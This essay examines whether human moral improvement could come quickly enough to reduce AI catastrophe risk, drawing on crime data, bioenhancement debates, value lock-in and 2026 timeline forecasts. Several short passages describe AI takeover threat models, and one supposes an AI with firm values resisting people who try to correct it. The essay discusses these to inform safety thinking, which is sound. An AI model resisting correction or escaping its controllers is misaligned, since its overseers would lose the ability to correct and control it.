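# Can whole populations become morally better fast enough to reduce the risk from AI?

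## What is moral improvement, and how can it be measured?

Moral improvement is a lasting change for the better in what people value or how they treat others. A single person can improve, and in principle a whole population can too. Many Enlightenment thinkers thought such progress was possible, and some thought it inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that confidence came to look naive in the twentieth century because of world wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage.

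Some people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope that humanity will become less violent, cooperate more or widen its moral concern in time to handle the technology safely. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how fast such changes happen, which nobody can judge without first knowing what is supposed to change.

### Values, behaviour and institutions

Values are what people care about and think right. Behaviour is what they do to one another. Institutions are the laws, police forces, courts, treaties and company rules that reward or punish conduct. Each can change without the others. A parliament can abolish the death penalty while most voters still want it, and a shopper can decide that factory farming is wrong but keep buying factory-farmed chicken.

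Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs or practices usually change first. Michele Moody-Adams holds that people first deepen their grasp of a moral idea and then build it into their practices. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges this view. If convictions have to change before laws can, reform can go only as fast as people are persuaded. If laws can change first, a government can act within months, though convictions may change later or not at all.

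Policing can improve people's behaviour with no sign that their values have changed. Ceará, a state of nearly nine million people in north-eastern Brazil, set up a motorcycle squad called RAIO (Rapid and Visible Response Patrols). The state screened the disciplinary records of the officers who joined, gave them 280 extra hours of training and paid them about 30% more. RAIO reached the state's 184 municipalities in stages. *Building Capacity from Within* (Mancha, Weintraub and Monteiro, 2026) compares places that had the squad with places still waiting for it, and estimates that RAIO cut homicides by 57% and robberies by 84%. Arrests also fell, so the patrols seem to have worked mainly by deterring crime rather than by putting more people in prison.

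The reverse also happened in Ceará in February 2020, when much of the military police, the force that patrols the streets, went on strike over pay for less than two weeks. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, estimates that police presence fell by about half and that homicides were 110% to 250% higher than expected from the previous five years' counts. The estimate of police presence is rough because it relies on a turnout figure from the police associations that the state never confirmed. The people of Ceará are unlikely to have become so much worse morally within two weeks, but the risk of arrest had changed, and their behaviour changed with it.

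In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell distinguish improvement "from a moral point of view" from moral progress in the most demanding sense. Fewer killings are an improvement of the first kind, whatever the cause. The second kind requires people to exercise their moral capacities, for instance by reasoning better about right and wrong, or by refraining from murder because they think it wrong. The long fall in European homicide since the Middle Ages may not meet this stricter standard, at least in its early stages, if strong states and growing markets explain it. The distinction is not sharp, because people who at first obey a rule out of fear can come to believe in it, and Buchanan and Powell think many have done so with the rule against killing.

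This difference matters a good deal for AI because good behaviour that depends on enforcement extends only as far as the enforcement, and a new technology can let people act where enforcement doesn't reach.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers prefer homicide as a measure of violence because a killing is hard to hide and means much the same thing in most countries and decades. The number of homicides can also change quickly. In large American cities, it fell by 18% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and by 51% from its peak in early 2022, according to JURIST's *Latest crime trends report projects historic low for US homicide cases* (2026). In the Council on Criminal Justice's *What’s Driving the Drop in Homicide?* (2026), seven experts suggested explanations for the decline up to the end of 2025, mostly focused policing, federal money for local governments and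 violence-prevention groups, and the return of ordinary life after the pandemic. None of them proposed that Americans had come to value life more. One of them, the sociologist Patrick Sharkey, warned that all such explanations are still hypotheses because researchers have produced very little causal evidence.

Homicide counts also reflect how often attacks are fatal, which depends partly on the weapons used. *Trends in the Lethality of Crime* (Berg and Rogers, 2025) compares American homicide records with a large household survey that asks people whether anyone has attacked, threatened or robbed them. Between 1994 and 2020, the rates of assault and robbery each fell by about 80%, while the homicide rate fell by only 29%, so homicide figures alone would miss most of the decline in violence. From 2019 to 2020, assaults fell by a quarter while homicides rose by almost 30%. The number of homicides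 per 1,000 assaults rose from 2 in 1994 to 7.2 in 2020. Berg and Rogers suspect that guns have become both more common and deadlier.

Better medicine can lower the murder count without any fall in violence. Harris, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *Murder and Medicine*, tested the idea that improved emergency care had been saving assault victims who would once have died. According to CBS News' *Fewer Murders As Medicine Advances*, the death rate among assault victims fell by nearly 70% between 1960 and 1999. If that is right, the murder rate hides much of the rise in serious violence over those decades. But Eckberg (2014) used victims' own reports of serious injury instead of police records, and found that lethality held steady from 1973 to 1999. Which conclusion is right depends on which count of non-fatal attacks is more reliable.

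Another weakness of war deaths as a measure is that they depend on the decisions of very few people. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), and at least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Deaths from one-sided violence, mostly attacks on civilians, rose more than fivefold in a year to about 76,500, mainly because of the massacres after a paramilitary force took the Sudanese city of El Fasher. In the same year, fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels killed fewer people than in any year since 2013. The world's population could become somewhat gentler or harsher without changing these totals much.

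Arrest totals are easy to misread because they depend on how many police officers are at work and which offences they look for, as well as on what people do. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) estimate that each additional American police officer prevents about 0.1 homicides. They also find that larger forces make fewer arrests for serious crimes and more for minor "quality-of-life" offences. Comparing arrests between two groups in the same city at the same time is safer, since the same police watch both.

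None of these figures measures values directly. Researchers mostly learn about values by surveying people's attitudes, but people know which answers sound good. When a smaller share of respondents express a prejudice, some people may have changed their minds and others may only have learned to keep quiet.

Economists and psychologists measure prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that benefit others at some sacrifice to oneself, by having people play games for real money. In the dictator game, one player receives, say, ten dollars and decides how much to pass to a stranger. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. The group earns the most if everyone gives, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. The sums are usually small and the players know that somebody is watching, so their generosity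 may be a poor guide to how they would act at the head of a company or an army.

Researchers can also use surveys to ask people whether they have recently given money, volunteered or helped a stranger. Unlike the games, these surveys cover ordinary life. But people can misremember what they did or exaggerate it to look good, and their answers also depend on how much help is needed. After an earthquake, many more people will truthfully report helping, even though their characters may not have changed.

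### Better by what standard?

Calling a change a moral improvement raises the question of whose standards apply. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) separates the question of what criteria define moral progress from the question of whether any change has met them. A moral nihilist, who thinks there are no moral values, denies that such criteria exist. A relativist accepts criteria but thinks they hold only within a culture. Postcolonial critics add that empires have justified conquest in the name of progress.

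A modest standard is enough for questions about AI risk: less violence, more cooperation, and concern for more beings. People will dispute each part of it. A revolutionary may think some violence is just. Cartels and armies cooperate in ways that harm everyone else. Some people think concern for animals or software detracts from duties to family and country. These disagreements are serious, but they matter less here than in a treatise on ethics, because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. Even a nihilist who wants to stay alive can ask whether fewer people are willing to kill, and whether that lowers the danger.

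We can judge whether a particular change is a moral improvement without settling whether humanity as a whole has become better. Buchanan and Powell make only these "local judgments", because a society can improve in one respect while getting worse in another, and there may be no way to add up the two.

### How to read the evidence

A randomised trial is the most trustworthy way to find out whether a programme changes people. Researchers decide by lot who takes part and who doesn't, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. If a later gap between them is larger than chance would readily produce, the programme caused it. Without the lottery, a course in kindness may look effective merely because kind people sign up for it. Researchers can't assign laws or religions to whole countries by lot, so to study the largest changes they have to rely on accidents such as the strike in Ceará.

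An effect size states how much a programme changed the outcome, often in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread between people. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire about helping average 50, with an SD of 10, so that about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. After a programme the participants average 52 and the comparison group 50. The effect is

(52 − 50) / 10 = 0.2 SD

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant now scores higher than 58% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the programme had no effect. A randomly chosen participant would outscore a randomly chosen non-participant about 56% of the time. The difference is real but too small to notice in a room full of people.

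An SD is a unit of spread, and it is hard to convert into numbers of crimes or deaths. Braga and Weisburd (2020) reanalyzed studies of hot spots policing, which puts extra police effort into the small places where crime clusters. When they compared crime rates directly, they found a 16% reduction, a more substantial effect than the usual SD-based calculation had suggested. The two methods also ranked the studies differently.

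Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than one time in twenty. A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes of a programme that has no effect still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one significant result, and can then report only that one. Preregistration guards against this by requiring researchers to publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data.

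Replication means repeating a study, usually with a larger sample and a plan fixed in advance, to see whether the result holds. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect of the same pattern. Under other definitions of success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median correlation, another measure of effect size, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For a comparison of two equal groups, that is equivalent to a drop from about 0.5 SD to 0.2 SD. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, some of which were partly due to luck.

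Much of the luck comes from publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave null ones unpublished. In a subsample of 200 papers, the same project estimated that about 90% of all claims were statistically significant, which overstates how often social scientists are right.

An effect can shrink in two further ways after a successful trial. Fade-out is the shrinking that happens once the programme ends. Scale-up loss is the shrinking that happens when the programme moves from a small, keen team to ordinary delivery for many people. Publication bias is easily mistaken for scale-up loss, as research on nudges shows. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter. They raised take-up of the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in journal articles, but by only 1.4 points in trials by two large American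 "nudge units", which work at scale. *RCTs to scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, attributes about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, so most of the apparent loss probably wasn't real.

These discounts multiply. If a published effect of 0.5 SD shrinks to 0.2 SD on replication, half of that fades within a year, and ordinary delivery halves the rest, 0.05 SD remains (both halvings are only for illustration). The average participant would then score higher than 52% of nonparticipants.

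### How AI could cause a catastrophe

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and they describe the dangers this would bring. Five of these dangers matter most for moral improvement.

AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend and become capable enough to disempower the people trying to control them. Someone may misuse AI, for example to engineer a pathogen or to build swarms of tiny armed drones. In a race between developers or states, whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety gains an advantage, which pressures more careful rivals to lower their own standards. A few people may use AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed human supporters, who can desert them, and an army and civil service of obedient machines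 would remove that check. Finally, one set of values may become fixed for a very long time, which is called value lock-in. A regime could bring this about by staffing itself with copies of a single AI system that could stay loyal indefinitely.

Moral improvement would help more against some of the five risks than others. One person or a small group could still misuse a pathogen, however decent the average person had become. Rivals can end up in a race because they don't trust each other, even though each may already mean well. Unintended goals are mainly an engineering fault, which kind engineers can also cause.

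## Which plans for AI safety count on people becoming better?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have made the most developed case that humanity must become morally better to survive its own inventions, though they had climate change and war in mind rather than AI. Other writers start from AI, and want people to widen their moral concern or improve their values before AI makes the present ones permanent. Pope Leo XIV has appealed to the conscience of those who build AI, though he thinks institutions are the most urgent need. These plans differ mainly in who would have to change.

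### Biomedical moral enhancement

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, argue roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to harm people than to help them, and technology has increased the power to harm so much that we could now end worthwhile life on Earth.
2. Human moral feelings evolved in groups of at most about 150 people. We care most about those close to us and about the near future, and we feel little guilt for harm that we merely allow or that we cause together with millions of others.
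3. Democracy can't make up for this, because voters share these biases and politicians need their votes.
4. Moral teachers have been at work since the Buddha, Confucius and Socrates, with only modest success.
5. Scientists should therefore look for drugs, genetic techniques or devices acting on the brain that would strengthen moral motivation, as a complement to education.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the book from which the article comes, Savulescu and Persson argue for turning to biology partly because they think education and social reform alone are unlikely to work fast enough.

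The third premise needs some defence, because a large electorate can be wiser than its members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Savulescu and Persson point out that the same arithmetic also applies when voters are more often wrong than right. If a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Real voters influence one another, so neither figure describes an actual election, but a bias that most people share won't cancel out however many people vote.

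Persson and Savulescu claim only that sufficient moral enhancement is possible in theory, and they admit that research may not achieve it in time, or at all. *Book review*, a blogger's review of their book *Unfit for the Future*, says that only one chapter is about enhancement itself and that the rest is mostly about why we need it.

They name two threats, climate change and war with weapons of mass destruction. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, extended the argument to existential risks in general, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. They were particularly worried that a small group might create a pathogen in a basement laboratory. They thought governments could prevent this only by drastically expanding surveillance, and proposed moral enhancement as a way to avoid both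 extinction and a police state.

Parts of the argument apply to AI. If an AI system can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, more people gain the power to do vast harm, as in the first premise. A company that rushes to release a dangerous model puts billions of strangers at risk, and its staff have no natural attachment to them. The argument is weaker for the risk that an AI system has unintended goals. Better-motivated engineers might test a system longer, but that would help only if the tests could find the fault.

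### Who would run the programme?

People as they are now would have to design, fund and supervise any programme to improve humanity. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, Andersson argues that people too morally deficient to deal with global warming are also too deficient to write good rules for altering everyone's mind, while people good enough to write those rules don't need the treatment. Andersson also complains that Persson and Savulescu's book contains no concrete method. Its candidates were oxytocin, a hormone that may increase trust, and SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Persson and Savulescu themselves wrote that nobody had yet found a treatment with sufficiently precise effects.

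Savulescu and Persson call this the bootstrapping problem and concede that people could misuse the techniques. They answer that the situation is desperate enough to justify the research anyway, but this doesn't remove the risk. Owen Schaefer gives a better reply in the discussion under Andersson's post. He suggests that people may judge well most of the time but occasionally fail with catastrophic results. If so, they can use their normally reliable judgment to guard against their lapses, as they already do when they pass laws.

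Even with the logical puzzle resolved, there is a practical problem. A government that could change its citizens' motives could change them in its own favour, and a would-be dictator would value such a programme more than anyone else.

Another commenter imagined how moral enhancement might spread without a central authority. If a treatment worked and employers preferred police officers, teachers and bankers who had taken it, people would take it to get jobs, even if they thought they were moral enough already. They would still be improved when they voted or brought up their children. The treatment might have useful effects globally even if not everyone took it. But someone else objected that employers and voters don't reward goodness as such. A company may prefer loyalty, and a government may prefer the right ideology. Loyalty could both help and hurt AI safety, because an AI company with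 a perfectly loyal staff would be better at keeping its secrets but more dangerous if its leaders tried to seize power.

### The freedom to do wrong

The philosopher John Harris objects that biomedical moral enhancement would take away people's freedom, including the freedom to do wrong. He thinks it is enough to make people better at reasoning. Rakić and Ćirković recount Rakić's reply that someone may come to understand that racial prejudice is wrong and still lack the motivation to act on that understanding.

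Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris that a woman too kind to commit murder is no less free than a murderer, so a treatment that gave other people her motives need not make them less free either. They also discuss a harder case, an imaginary "God machine" that removes a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as it arises. Rakić and Ćirković think "police machine" would be a better name. Even a democratically elected government that controlled such a machine would be deciding what its citizens may want.

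Whether the treatment is compulsory therefore matters a good deal. Coyne (2018) notes in *An Unfit Future* that Persson and Savulescu called for compulsory moral enhancement in their 2008 paper but had apparently dropped this condition by 2012. Rakić and Ćirković insist that enhancement be voluntary. They want it to give people a longer view of the future and more respect for one another's liberty.

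A voluntary programme respects freedom but fails in the case that worries Rakić and Ćirković most, since someone planning to release a pathogen is unlikely to volunteer. A compulsory programme might reach that person, but only if the state could find and treat everyone, and a state with that much control could search people's homes for pathogens instead.

### Widening the circle of moral concern

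Moral circle expansion is the attempt to get people to consider the interests of more kinds of beings, such as farmed animals or software that can feel. Its advocates mostly want to improve the distant future rather than prevent a catastrophe in the next few years.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, made an early case for spreading values, using simple arithmetic. Let P be the probability that humanity survives and spreads through space, and let S be the share of influence over that future held by people with your values. If a future without those values is worth almost nothing to you, the expected value of the future is roughly proportional to

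P × S

Raising either factor by 1% raises the product by 1%. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to change the odds of extinction by 0.1%, because almost everyone already wants to survive and governments will spend billions on it. The same organisation might increase the number of supporters of an unusual moral view by 1% to 10%, because it starts with so few. On those guesses, spreading the view does 10 to 100 times as much good.

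The advantage shrinks as a view becomes popular. If 50 million people already hold it, 50,000 converts add only 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that today's converts will still matter when somebody decides how the future will go. Tomasik thought that most values would probably be lost over time unless people found a way to lock them in.

Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute to study how moral concern spreads, later ranked moral circle expansion above AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers want. Anthis doubted that survival would be good in itself. A civilisation that spread through space might create huge numbers of beings able to suffer, including software minds with no face or voice to arouse sympathy. Humans have long exploited weaker creatures, and their descendants might do so on a far larger scale, for labour, experiments or entertainment.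 Anthis put the expected value of the far future close to zero, and so thought improving it was more important than preserving it. Anthis also argued that few people were working on the problem and that advanced AI might soon fix society's values in place. Anthis conceded that technical research is probably easier than social change, and thought this was the best argument for working on alignment instead.

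Even if Anthis is right, wider concern for animals would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* also concedes that work on attitudes towards animals is unlikely to affect existential risk much. Concern for future generations is an exception, because people who cared more about their descendants would take fewer chances with AI now, provided they were among those making the decisions.

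### Values that might become permanent

Suppose engineers succeed in building AI systems that do exactly what people want. People want some bad things, and they probably make moral mistakes they haven't noticed. These systems would help them make the same mistakes more efficiently. If people's values were then locked in, nobody could correct the mistakes later. According to this argument, people need to improve before they build their values into AI.

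How far the argument holds depends on what AI systems learn from. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* describes an imaginary woman, Mary, who believes that animals' interests matter but keeps eating them because changing her diet is too much effort. An AI system that inferred her values from her shopping would adopt her habits, but one built to follow the values she would endorse on reflection might treat animals well even if she did not change. For the second kind of system, improving people's considered opinions could therefore help more than improving their conduct.

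MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tries to estimate what is at stake. He separates the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe from how good the future will be if it does. For illustration, he takes an 80% chance of surviving this century and a future only 10% as good as the best one feasible, and says these figures are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add

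0.2 × 10% = 2%

of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk of catastrophe alone, would add

0.8 × 90% = 72%

which is 36 times as much. The comparison is between two complete successes, and nobody knows how to achieve either. MacAskill regards doubts about whether anyone can do much to improve the future as the strongest objection to his position, and for that reason he ranks the two goals as roughly equal priorities.

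Most of the proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* don't require the public to become more virtuous. They include preventing autocracy, slowing the fastest phase of AI progress and making important commitments explicitly temporary. The paper describes its proposals only as potential actions.

He also wants advanced AI to have "good, reflective values" and to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. These two aims can conflict. A fully corrigible system is only as good as the people who control it, so their faults still matter. A system with firm values might refuse to serve a dictator, but it might also resist people who discovered that its values were wrong.

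### Would other groups push back?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks trying to change society's long-term values is a poor use of altruistic effort. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), he writes that the goal seems far-fetched and would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, summarizes Christiano's argument as the claim that spreading values is often a zero-sum game, because when one group promotes its values, others promote opposing ones and the efforts cancel out. Tomasik resisted this argument at first but later accepted much of it. He now disowns his own essay insofar as it encourages people to push their values when everyone would do better by compromising.

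Baumann replies that values are rarely exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare. Baumann adds that some advocacy consists of arguments that help listeners work out what they believe, which people with any values can welcome. Ideas such as concern for all sentient beings may also leave most people indifferent without provoking them to fight for the opposite.

The last reply is the weakest. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* describes how a campaign might backfire. If most American Democrats visibly became vegan, Republicans might eat more meat to set themselves apart. This is a guess that its author holds only weakly, but it shows how people could come to oppose even a compassionate cause once it became part of a political identity.

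Christiano's objection is much weaker against efforts to reduce violence or encourage people to keep agreements, since nearly everyone gains from those. It applies best to efforts to promote contested ideals, such as a particular view of what an ideal future would contain. The prospect of lock-in makes contests over such ideals more dangerous, because a group that expects the winner's values to last forever has a strong reason to build advanced AI first and may neglect safety to do so.

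### Moral renewal or better institutions?

Pope Leo XIV has made the best-known public appeal for moral renewal in response to AI. His encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is about protecting the human person in an age of AI. Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary* (2026) lists among the encyclical's key ideas a "civilisation of love" as an alternative to the "culture of power". If the appeal succeeded, it would lower AI risk by weakening the motives behind races, autonomous weapons and seizures of power. Developers and politicians who cared less about winning would find it easier to stop when a system looked dangerous.

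The Pope wants rules and institutions as well as a change of heart. His encyclical called for robust regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). On 30 October 2026 he spoke at the Vatican to AI researchers and other experts, at a meeting organised by the Church's bioethics academy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the speech, published in Italian as Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said we already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lack institutions to put them into practice, above all international ones, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. He called this perhaps the most urgent challenge, and urged governments due to meet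 in Geneva that November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. In *Report from the Vatican* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was at the meeting, endorses the whole speech.

If the Pope is right, waiting for people to discover better values would be a mistake. Persson and Savulescu could reply that somebody has to want the institutions first. In their view, rich countries had the money and technology to deal with climate change and lacked only the political will.

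The eradication of smallpox suggests that institutions can sometimes succeed without people becoming morally better. A commenter on Andersson's post notes that the disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and that countries eradicated it by working together through international bodies. But every country gained from the end of smallpox, and none gave up an advantage over its rivals by vaccinating its people. Governments and companies that hold back on AI may have to give up such an advantage, so they would need either more goodwill or a reliable way to check that their rivals were holding back too.

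### How many people would have to change?

How many people must become better depends on the danger as well as on the plan. If a single person can use AI to cause a catastrophe, a plan has to change even the few people who would want destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it, whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". Biomedical enhancement must meet this requirement when its advocates propose it as a defence against homemade pathogens.

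Moral improvement has less to achieve when the obstacle is an election. A law to slow down AI development, or to tax carbon, needs only a majority of voters or their representatives, and the rest have to obey it whether or not they have improved. Small changes in motivation could decide the outcome only if the public was almost evenly divided.

Advocates of wider moral concern can sometimes succeed with only a minority's support. Baumann points out that societies have adopted basic welfare laws for farmed animals, and rules on stunning them before slaughter, even though most people care fairly little about these animals. These measures prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether a minority with good values could bargain with everyone else for a much better future, even if most people never shared its views.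 A minority is most likely to get its way when others have to give up little, as they do when animals are stunned before slaughter. A long delay in building advanced AI could require them to give up far more.

Plans that focus on AI developers and political leaders need the fewest people to change. Baumann suggests "shaping the values of the people who shape technology" as a way to combine moral advocacy with technical work. Persuading a few thousand people is a far smaller task than improving several billion, but everyone else then depends on the values of those few.

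## How large a change would be needed, and by when?

Any plan has to change the people it targets before AI becomes able to cause the catastrophe. AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, give a rough deadline. In late 2026, several of the best-known timelines became much shorter.

### How much time is left

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

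Their main reason was a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts.

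Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. Paul Christiano, the critic of moral advocacy, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

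There are good objections to the shortest forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report covers only how fast AI is automating AI research. An AI that excels at this might still lack the data to master other fields, and people who expect slow progress were mostly doubtful about that step already. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times those Google observes in its own.

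In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think how fast AI changes the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, dangers that depend on AI spreading through governments and the economy could take many years to develop. Their argument is less reassuring about a system that escapes control inside the company that built it, since nobody else would need to adopt it first.

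A panel of experts and skilled forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later still, with a median date of 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. It answered in April and May 2026, before the developments that led others to revise their forecasts.

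All these dates are uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter. The large revision followed in November. A forecast that can move this much in three months can also move back, but recent errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. It would therefore be unwise to base a safety plan on the later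 dates.

### Two years, ten years or thirty

Because the forecasts disagree so much, it is best to judge any plan against three time horizons: about two years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The first matches the AI Futures Project's forecast. The second allows for several years of delay, or for institutions that are slow to adopt AI. The third goes a little beyond the expert panel's median.

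The two-year horizon rules out almost everything that works by raising better children, however well it works. A ten-year-old who starts a school programme today that really does make children kinder will be twelve in two years and have no influence on AI policy. In ten years the child will be twenty, able to vote, and may have just started work at an AI company. In thirty years the child will be forty, and people who went through the programme may be running companies and ministries.

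A programme of moral improvement would have less time to work than the full period before a dangerous AI system is built. Someone has to design the programme, test it and persuade governments to pay for it before it reaches many people. If that takes five years and the system is ten years away, the programme has only five years to work. It has even less time to influence decisions about how to build the system, because those are made earlier.

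Deliberately slowing AI development could give a plan for moral improvement more time to work. If the remaining development would take two years at full speed, developers would have to slow to a fifth of that speed to make it last ten years, and to a fifteenth to make it last thirty. A six-month pause might give engineers time to finish important tests, but it would do little to help a whole population become morally better.

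Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project had already published two sets of proposals in the summer of 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A* and *How to pace the US frontier*. The idea has some support within the field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

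But a slowdown long enough to matter here would need rival companies, and probably rival states, to cooperate. If people won't agree to slow down until they have become more cooperative, a plan can't rely on the slowdown to give them time to change. Such a plan works only if fear, self-interest or existing goodwill is enough to bring about the slowdown.

Slow programmes may still be useful, since nobody knows how much time is left. Suppose there is a 30% chance that at least ten years remain, and that a programme given ten years would cut the risk by a tenth. It would then cut the overall risk by about 3%, assuming that AI is equally dangerous whether it comes early or late.

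### When one person is enough

The size of the change needed depends on the kind of danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers whether some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states become far better at policing and at governing the world together. By devastation he means killing at least 15% of the world's population, or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. He claims that it would be unreasonable to feel sure that no such technology exists, though he doesn't say that one does. One remedy he considers is changing what people want, which he calls "preference modification".

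Bostrom first imagines that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A few people would use one out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, for ransom, or just to see what happened. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they can't be deterred and make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could release a pathogen that would end civilisation, persuading half of them not to would make almost no difference.

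Less powerful weapons would require more attackers. If each bomb destroyed one city, several hundred people might have to act before civilisation collapsed, so halving the number willing to do so could matter. But nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. Bostrom therefore thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

He doesn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Let N be the number of destructive people who can use the technology, and T the number it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose T is equally likely to fall within any of k powers of ten. If k is 3, for example, it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Catastrophe follows if N is at least as large as T, so as long as N lies within the range, the probability is

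log₁₀(N) / k

Halving a number lowers its base-10 logarithm by 0.301, so halving N lowers the probability by 0.301/k. That is about 10 percentage points when k is 3 and about 5 points when k is 6.

If k is 3 and there are 1,000 destructive people, catastrophe is certain. With 500, the probability is still 90%. Lowering it to 50% would require cutting their number from 1,000 to about 32, a reduction of 97%. If k is 6 and there are a million to begin with, reaching 50% requires a reduction of 99.9%.

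Halving the number of destructive people looks more useful if the danger is not close to certain at the start. With k at 3, going from 32 destructive people to 16 lowers the probability from 50% to 40%, a fifth less risk. Bostrom's 5% and 10% are best read as applying to a world already in great danger.

His result also depends on treating the number of attackers needed as the main unknown. Suppose instead that one successful attack is enough, but that attackers act independently and most of them fail. If λ is the number of successful attacks to expect over some period, the chance of at least one is

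1 − e^(−λ)

Halving the number of attackers halves λ, with very different results depending on where it starts:

| Successful attacks expected | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving the attackers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% |
| 1.4 | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

Halving the number of people who would still attempt an attack nearly halves the chance of a successful one if that chance is already low, but barely reduces it if many attacks would otherwise succeed. Moral improvement would therefore work best alongside measures that make attacks difficult, such as controls on dangerous materials or on what AI systems will explain.

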